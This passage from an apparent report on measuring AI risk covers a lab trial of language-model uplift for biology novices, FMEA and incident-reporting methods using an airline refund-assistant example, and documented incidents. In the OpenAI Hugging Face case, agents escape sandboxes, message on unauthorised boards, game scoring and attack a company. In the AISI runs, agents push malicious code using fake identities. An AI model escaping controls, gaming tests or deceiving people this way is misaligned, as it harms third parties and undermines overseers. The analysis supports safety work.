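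Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The main outcome provides little evidence because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the rate without them was 6.6%. At that rate, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By the usual formula, the trial would have needed about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

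Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the people with access to the models, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

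### Benchmark scores for models of the same period

Hong and colleagues chose the models based on their scores on biology benchmarks, including tests of laboratory protocols and virology. Leading models were already outperforming experts on such benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

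Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. The 27% prediction was much too high, since only 5.2% of novices with models completed it, and the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 13%. But the predicted ratio, 27 ÷ 12 = 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval for that ratio. So the trial shows that the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model's help, but not that they overestimated how much a model multiplies the success rate. A risk model that used 27% instead of 5.2% would still overstate the number of successes about fivefold.

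Language models seem to help novices more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than novices using them, so novices didn't make full use of the models' ability even without laboratory work. The 4.16 and the 1.42 aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and measured success differently.

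Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

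Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but this is hard to interpret because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

The trial is good evidence against treating a benchmark score as a direct estimate of what novices can do in a laboratory. It doesn't show that the benchmarks mismeasured the models' knowledge, and it is only weak evidence that the models gave no help. The problem was in assuming that if a model can answer a question, an inexperienced person using it can carry out the work.

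The result also has limited relevance to the models of late 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the benefit. Zhang's study came out in the same month but didn't involve a laboratory, so it isn't a replication of the trial.

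Trials are also impractical for rare harms. In the previous section, the refund assistant caused a loss in 0.04% of refund questions. Suppose the airline randomly sends half its customers to the policy page instead, and the page causes losses half as often. The airline would need about 118,000 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and collecting them would take more than two years. If it instead counted customers who received a false rule, at rates of 0.8% and 0.4%, it would need about 5,800 in each group.

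### The attack on Hugging Face

Incidents can provide evidence about failures that are too rare or dangerous to study in a trial. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

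OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four behaviours that contributed to the incident. The agents cheated to get better scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also blames gaps in its safeguards. It had systems for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests.

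The evidence about impossible tasks is fairly strong. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Agents may have spent longer on them and so had more time to find the board, but persistence would still be part of the explanation.

It is less clear what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the program would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The program had no such check. OpenAI also describes this mistake, so the accounts overlap, but their difference in emphasis matters for choosing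 a fix. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that can already produce them. Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI now plans to do, addresses the problem under either account.

The training explanation is the least certain. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It says rewards for cheating may have reinforced this behaviour. But the model might also have found more ways to cheat because it was becoming more capable.

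METR could not check this explanation, because the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned repairs were outside its investigation. It also had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of their errors and expects it missed others. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's repairs would address the cause.

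Published tests had measured part of the problem before the attack. METR's June evaluation found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and one agent's cheating rate is weak evidence of how hundreds of agents will act together.

OpenAI built a more relevant test only after the incident. It measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This is experimental evidence that the setup greatly affects how often a model compromises infrastructure, but it doesn't explain why the model did so without the ChatGPT setup.

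### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had also measured cheating in cybersecurity tests. It ran five models 475 times each, and all five tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) dates the results to 21 July, about a week after the Hugging Face attack.

On 28 July, AISI discovered a more serious problem in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

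Unlike at OpenAI, the agents did not escape from a closed test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. It identifies several contributing factors:

- The agents pursued their goal persistently.
- The task was hard, and some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules.
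- AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agents not to target real people.

AISI doesn't claim to know how much each factor contributed. Faulty instructions can't be the full explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure when the agents recognised that their actions were real, so evaluation awareness might have made this behaviour more or less likely.

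A follow-up experiment could separate some of these causes. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), accounting for all but one of the 10 runs with such actions. If AISI corrected the instructions and the true rate stayed at 21%, 15 new runs with that model would all be free of unsanctioned actions only about 3% of the time. AISI would first need to contain the agents and stop them from building on one another's work.

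The earlier cheating rates would have been a poor guide to which model needed the closest monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher cheating rate of the two models above, but took unsanctioned actions in only 1 of 35 runs (3%). The comparison is loose because AISI had tested Mythos Preview for cheating, not Mythos 5. Breaking the rules of an exercise is also different from deceiving a real person, even if the same persistence contributes to both.

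### Why incident counts are not rates

AISI's report is unusually helpful because it gives the number of runs. But the 21% for Mythos 5 is less certain than it would be if the 43 runs had been independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

The denominator for the Hugging Face attack, the total number of agents, is much less precise. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands, and OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. The agents influenced one another, so neither percentage is the chance that an agent working alone would attack anyone.

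Pan and colleagues classify causes from incident reports that lack denominators, but do not calculate rates from them. They want AI incident registries to also publish how much the systems are used.

Incident reports can also misrepresent how common each cause is. Suppose the refund assistant gives 600 false answers from superseded policies and 200 from invented rules. Customers who quote an old rule may accept that it has changed, so only 1% complain. Those who quote a rule that never existed are more likely to argue, and 10% complain. The airline receives 6 complaints about superseded policies and 20 about invented rules, and may conclude that the less common failure is the main problem.

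Harmless cases are particularly likely to go unreported. If an agent looks for a way out of its test environment and fails, it may harm no one and set off no alarm. AISI discovered its incident through unusual data transfers three days after the behaviour began. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour. Both incidents happened with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off, so they can show a possible mechanism but not how often it would cause problems in public use.

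### Returning incidents to the analysis

Engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to learn from incidents. They record the failure, investigate its cause, fix it and check whether the fix worked. They then use the results to update the FMEA, the map of causes and measurements, and the test set.

Suppose a customer complains that the refund assistant gave her the wrong deadline. The log shows that the retriever returned the current policy and the model read it correctly. But a partner airline operated her flight, so the partner's rules applied. None of the three failure modes in the airline's FMEA covers this. The team had also left the booking system outside its analysis, so the assistant could not find out which airline operated the flight.

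| Where the incident goes | What changes |
|---|---|
| FMEA | The boundary now includes the booking system, and a new row covers answers that apply the wrong airline's policy |
| Map | A new observation: the booking shows a partner's flight and the answer uses the airline's own rule. The team marks it "unmeasured" until it runs a test |
| Test set | New questions cover several partners, fares and ways of asking |

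The new test questions should cover more than the original complaint, because an engineer could fix that one answer without fixing the cause. The airline should also report the results on these questions separately. If it keeps adding questions from past failures to its general accuracy test, the test will match what customers ask less and less.

Checking a repair requires records from before and after it. Pan and colleagues recommend logs that link each failure to the system's version, the amount of use, the information retrieved, the permissions checked and any human intervention. Suppose the airline confirms 12 of these errors in 30,000 questions before the repair and 3 in 30,000 after it. If the repair had no effect, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A drop from 4 errors to 1 would happen by chance about 19% of the time, so the airline would have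 to wait for more data or test the repair directly.

OpenAI's response before the Hugging Face attack shows how the loop can fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says one team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service, which also erased the messages, but the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its importance. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

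The repair had fixed a technical weakness but had not changed the agents' reasons for exploiting it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI refined its monitoring methods while investigating the incident, so a fair check would use incidents that played no part in that work. In its own tests, AISI found that models often did not reason in writing about cheating, so monitoring written reasoning alone could miss those cases.

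### Signs that the map needs revision

Some incidents call only for a new test question. Others suggest that the team's account of the causes is wrong or incomplete:

- **The incident fits no row.** The partner airline's flight is an example. If several incidents fit no row, the team should reconsider the system boundary before adding more rows.
- **A cause with good test results produces an incident.** The test conditions may differ from real use, or the grader may miss the failure.
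- **Scores improve, but confirmed failures per 1,000 uses do not fall.** The test may measure a minor cause, or customers may have started asking different questions.
- **A failure returns by another route after a repair.** The agents at OpenAI rebuilt their message board within days, which suggests that the repair addressed the route and not the cause.
- **A control was absent or out of date.** AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. In an FMEA, an old detection rating can hide the same mistake.
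- **A trial contradicts a number in the risk model.** If experts expect 27% of novices to succeed and about 5% do, the team should replace the estimate and check any others that relied on the same reasoning.
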